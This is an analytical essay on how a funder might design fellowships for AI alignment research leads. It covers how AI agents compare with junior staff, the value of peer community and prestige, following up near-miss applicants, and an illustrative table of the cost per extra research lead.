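Agents now do some of the work that junior researchers used to do. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. Both figures had risen sharply since March, perhaps partly because researchers had learned which tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained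 model). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

Perhaps, then, a fellow needs no staff. Someone who directs a dozen agents has to divide up a problem, write clear instructions and notice bad work. If agents soon do most junior research, leading a team may consist mainly of these tasks, and the money for two salaries would buy far more research if spent on computing.

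People still have to check what agents produce. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". When the company published a set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day after finding a sign error, and revised 14 others. A fellow working alone would have to do all this checking, and nobody else in the group would know the work well enough to challenge it.

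Staff also matter because the field needs people who can train others. Fellows who direct only agents would have unusually powerful tools, but they would still be what Laudel and Gläser call colleagues, who do independent research without training others.

A first team of two people with a generous allowance for agents would be a sensible starting point. The funder should not let the fellow convert both salaries into computing. It should also reconsider the split between people and agents every year, because the evidence about agents will soon be out of date.

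Fellows need time to supervise and check all this work. Academic schemes mainly protect them from teaching and administration, and a university host should still promise that. In a company, the bigger threat is reassignment, so the contract needs to rule it out. The founder of a new organisation may lose half the year to raising money and running an office. Astra already gives its fellows research management, and an independence fellowship could pay for a part-time administrator. Funders can spot lost time early enough to act if they ask fellows twice a year how they spent the previous two weeks.

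### Company and reputation

Harvard's junior fellows eat with one another and with senior professors every week. Alignment fellows can already get something similar in Berkeley, where Constellation hosts researchers and organisations in one building. Mentors on Constellation's Astra Fellowship come from AI companies, non-profits such as Redwood Research, the funder Coefficient Giving and the research organisation RAND. OpenAI's safety fellows can also work at Constellation.

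The mix at Harvard, which includes classicists and chemists, is broader than at an alignment centre, where people may have different employers but read the same papers and worry about the same problems. A fellowship could also invite statisticians, security engineers and experienced laboratory heads. Fellows in other cities could spend a week together every three months. A senior researcher who has dinner with ten fellows spends far less time than they would on ten separate meetings, which matters when senior people are scarce.

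A fellowship's prestige is much harder to copy. It helps academics because hiring committees and grant panels have to judge strangers. Alignment employers told MATS that they relied mostly on having worked with someone or on a trusted colleague's word. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a reader complains that organisations have no shared framework for judging ability, and that staff who recruit as a sideline avoid risk by favouring people they know. Such employers may ignore a new fellowship. The Sloan Fellowship took decades to build its reputation, and an alignment funder does not have that long.

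These habits could also make a good label unusually valuable, because a strong researcher whom nobody in Berkeley or London knows has no other easy way to show that they can lead. A biomedical department usually has a fixed number of posts, so a label may only change who gets one. But alignment organisations may be leaving lead positions empty because they can't find anyone they trust. If so, reliable information about candidates would increase the number of leads.

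A new scheme can earn that trust faster by giving employers evidence about its fellows. MATS recommends that the field's mentors evaluate researchers in a standard way. With a fellow's consent, a funder could similarly share a short assessment of what the fellow has led and what the people they supervised thought of them. It could also put a few hiring managers on its selection panel so that they see the candidates for themselves, though they might choose people they were about to hire anyway.

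To test whether the fellowship's name makes candidates more attractive to employers, the funder could send hiring managers fictional CVs that differ only in whether they mention the fellowship, telling the managers beforehand that the CVs are made up. Until there is evidence that the name helps, the fellowship should offer enough money, time and authority to be worth having without any prestige.

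### Near-losers and their alternatives

Following up with applicants who narrowly missed the award keeps some good people in the field by telling them they came close, and it shows the funder what happens to similar people who don't get it. Alignment has no equivalent of NIH's grant database, so a funder would have to ask these applicants directly, but in a field this small it should be able to find most of them.

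To detect an effect as large as the Veni's, a funder needs about 90 people on each side of the funding cutoff. A scheme with ten near-winners and ten near-losers a year would take nine years to reach that number. Five such schemes could reach it in two if they pooled their records, although they would still have to wait several years for the careers to develop. They would need applicants' permission to share the records and a common definition of a research lead, and they would have to check whether one scheme's near-losers had won another's award.

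How much good a fellowship can do also depends on what near-losers can do instead. In countries with many funders, winning often makes little difference because losers find money elsewhere. Ghirelli and colleagues cite a study of American economists in which National Science Foundation grants slightly helped young economists but had no effect on the rest. Another study, of a Swiss programme, found no significant effect on career progress. Near-losers in alignment also seem to have good alternatives, because AI companies pay well and promote people quickly. A near-loser who joins a company's safety team may be managing people sooner than the winner.

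But a company job doesn't help researchers whose agenda the company doesn't want to pursue, who can't get a visa for the country where the jobs are, or who want to study the company's models as outsiders. These researchers may depend on two or three funders, any of which can pause its programme. Their position is closer to that of the scientists in the former Soviet Union and Chile, for whom winning a grant did make a difference.

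Both descriptions fit some applicants, so the size of the effect depends partly on whom the funder selects and what it wants. The funder should expect a small effect if it values a company team lead as much as an independent one, and a larger effect if it wants research done outside the companies and selects people who couldn't easily do that research without its support.

Asking applicants what they would do if rejected would help a funder tell these groups apart. But if the answers affect who wins, applicants will soon learn to say they have no alternatives. The funder could keep the answers from the panel and use them only to evaluate the scheme, then change the eligibility rules if most narrowly rejected applicants led teams anyway.

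### What an extra lead might cost

An invented example shows how much the size of the effect matters. Suppose a funder supports 20 fellows at $400,000 a year each for three years, for a total of $24 million. Suppose also that 65.6 per cent of them become research leads, the rate at which the National Cancer Institute's K99 awardees won R01-type grants, and that only 32.4 per cent would have done so without the award, the rate for unsuccessful applicants whose proposals reviewers discussed. The award would then raise the rate by 33.2 percentage points.

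| Share of the gap that the award causes | Rise in each fellow's chance of becoming a lead | Extra leads among 20 fellows | Cost per extra lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 33.2 points | 6.6 | $3.6 million |
| 56 per cent, the highest share in the matched study of NIH's postdoctoral fellowship | 18.6 points | 3.7 | $6.5 million |
| 3 points in every 11, as in the 14-programme comparison of near-winners and near-losers | 9.1 points | 1.8 | $13 million |

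In every row, about 13 of the 20 fellows become leads. A funder that took credit for all of them would calculate a cost of $1.8 million per lead, which is half the lowest figure in the table and about a seventh of the highest.

The ratio of 3 to 11 is a rough guide. It comes from a study of whether applicants won more money from the same funder, not whether they became leads. The 11 points are the gap between all winners and all losers, whereas the K99 gap already leaves out the weaker half of the applicants, so applying the ratio to the K99 gap may remove some of the selection effect twice and make the award look worse than it is. The 3 points are uncertain and apply only near the funding line. None of the 14 programmes is known to have held back most of its money until the winner found a faculty post, as the K99/R00 does.

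The cost per extra lead would be higher if some fellows took lead positions that near-losers would otherwise have filled, because the field would gain fewer leads than the table suggests. A realistic computing budget would raise the cost even more. With a team of three and Astra's computing allowance, at about $1 million a year, the same 20 fellows would cost $60 million. Each extra lead would then cost $9 million if the whole K99 gap were causal, and $33 million if only 3 of every 11 points were.

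The money also pays for three years of research, which a funder might have supported anyway. In the $400,000 version, each fellow also has a colleague who may later become a lead. If these colleagues moved up at the same 35 per cent rate as postdocs who left ERC teams, seven of the 20 would become leads. Some would have done so without the fellowship, but even two extra leads would more than double the total in the least favourable row and cut the cost of each extra lead to about $6 million.
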